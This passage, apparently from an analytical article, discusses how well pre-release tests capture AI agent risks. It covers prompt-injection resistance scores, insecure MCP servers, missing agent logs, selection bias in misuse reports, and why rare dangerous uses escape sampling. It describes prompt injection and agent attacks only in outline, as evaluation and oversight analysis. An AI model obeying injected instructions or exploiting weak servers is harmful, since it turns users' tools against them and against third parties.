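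The relevant pre-release test measures resistance to prompt injection, in which text from a website, message or tool contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of these attacks, compared with 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, about two in a thousand attacks would still succeed. OpenAI has retired an older test built around connectors because recent models score too well on it. Adding more third-party servers to the current tests could reveal new weaknesses in the model's resistance to attack, but would not measure what it can do for the user.

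Insecure servers can indirectly affect a capability assessment because they give an attacking model easier targets. The model may succeed more often against real companies than against simulated networks that contain no such servers. In that case, the testers may have adequate tools but outdated simulated targets.

Part of the NSA's criticism may also be out of date. The NSA cites the November 2025 version of the specification and warns that attackers could hijack sessions, but the July 2026 version removed sessions from the protocol. Its advice on permissions, and on servers that change after approval, is still relevant.

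### Missing logs and untried tools

The NSA also found that many MCP systems keep little or no record of what agents do. After an accident, the owner may not be able to tell which tool the agent called or what permission it had. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the pre-release tests included a similar tool.

The cases that reach the public have been selected in several ways. Guru and colleagues chose 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones because these had enough detail to classify. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33 per cent in the first half of their study to 56 per cent in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic says its September 2026 report covers the most notable cases of misuse it has found, not typical ones. Such cases can prove that an attack is possible, but dividing their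 number by the number of users would not give a meaningful rate.

Companies also differ in how much they report. Anthropic has published several detailed accounts of misuse, so a simple tally of incidents could make its models look more dangerous than those of a company that publishes nothing. There may be no central record of what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. A business that loses data because of its own agent may have good reasons not to report it.

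Even a complete and random sample of calls could miss rare events. If an event happens in a fraction p of calls, a sample of n calls contains none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5 per cent when p ≈ 3/n. A rate of three per million would therefore still be plausible after a million calls with no cases, and a service with Atlassian's traffic would have about 15 cases every working day at that rate. Anthropic's published groups are even less sensitive, because the company excludes any activity that involves too few calls or customers. This protects privacy, but it would also hide the first person to find a dangerous use for a new tool.

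Usage records and incident reports cover only tools that someone has tried. If an MCP server published in April could take a model over a capability threshold, but nobody had connected it yet, the server would not affect any usage figure or incident report. Only a test with that server connected could reveal the added capability before someone else discovers it.
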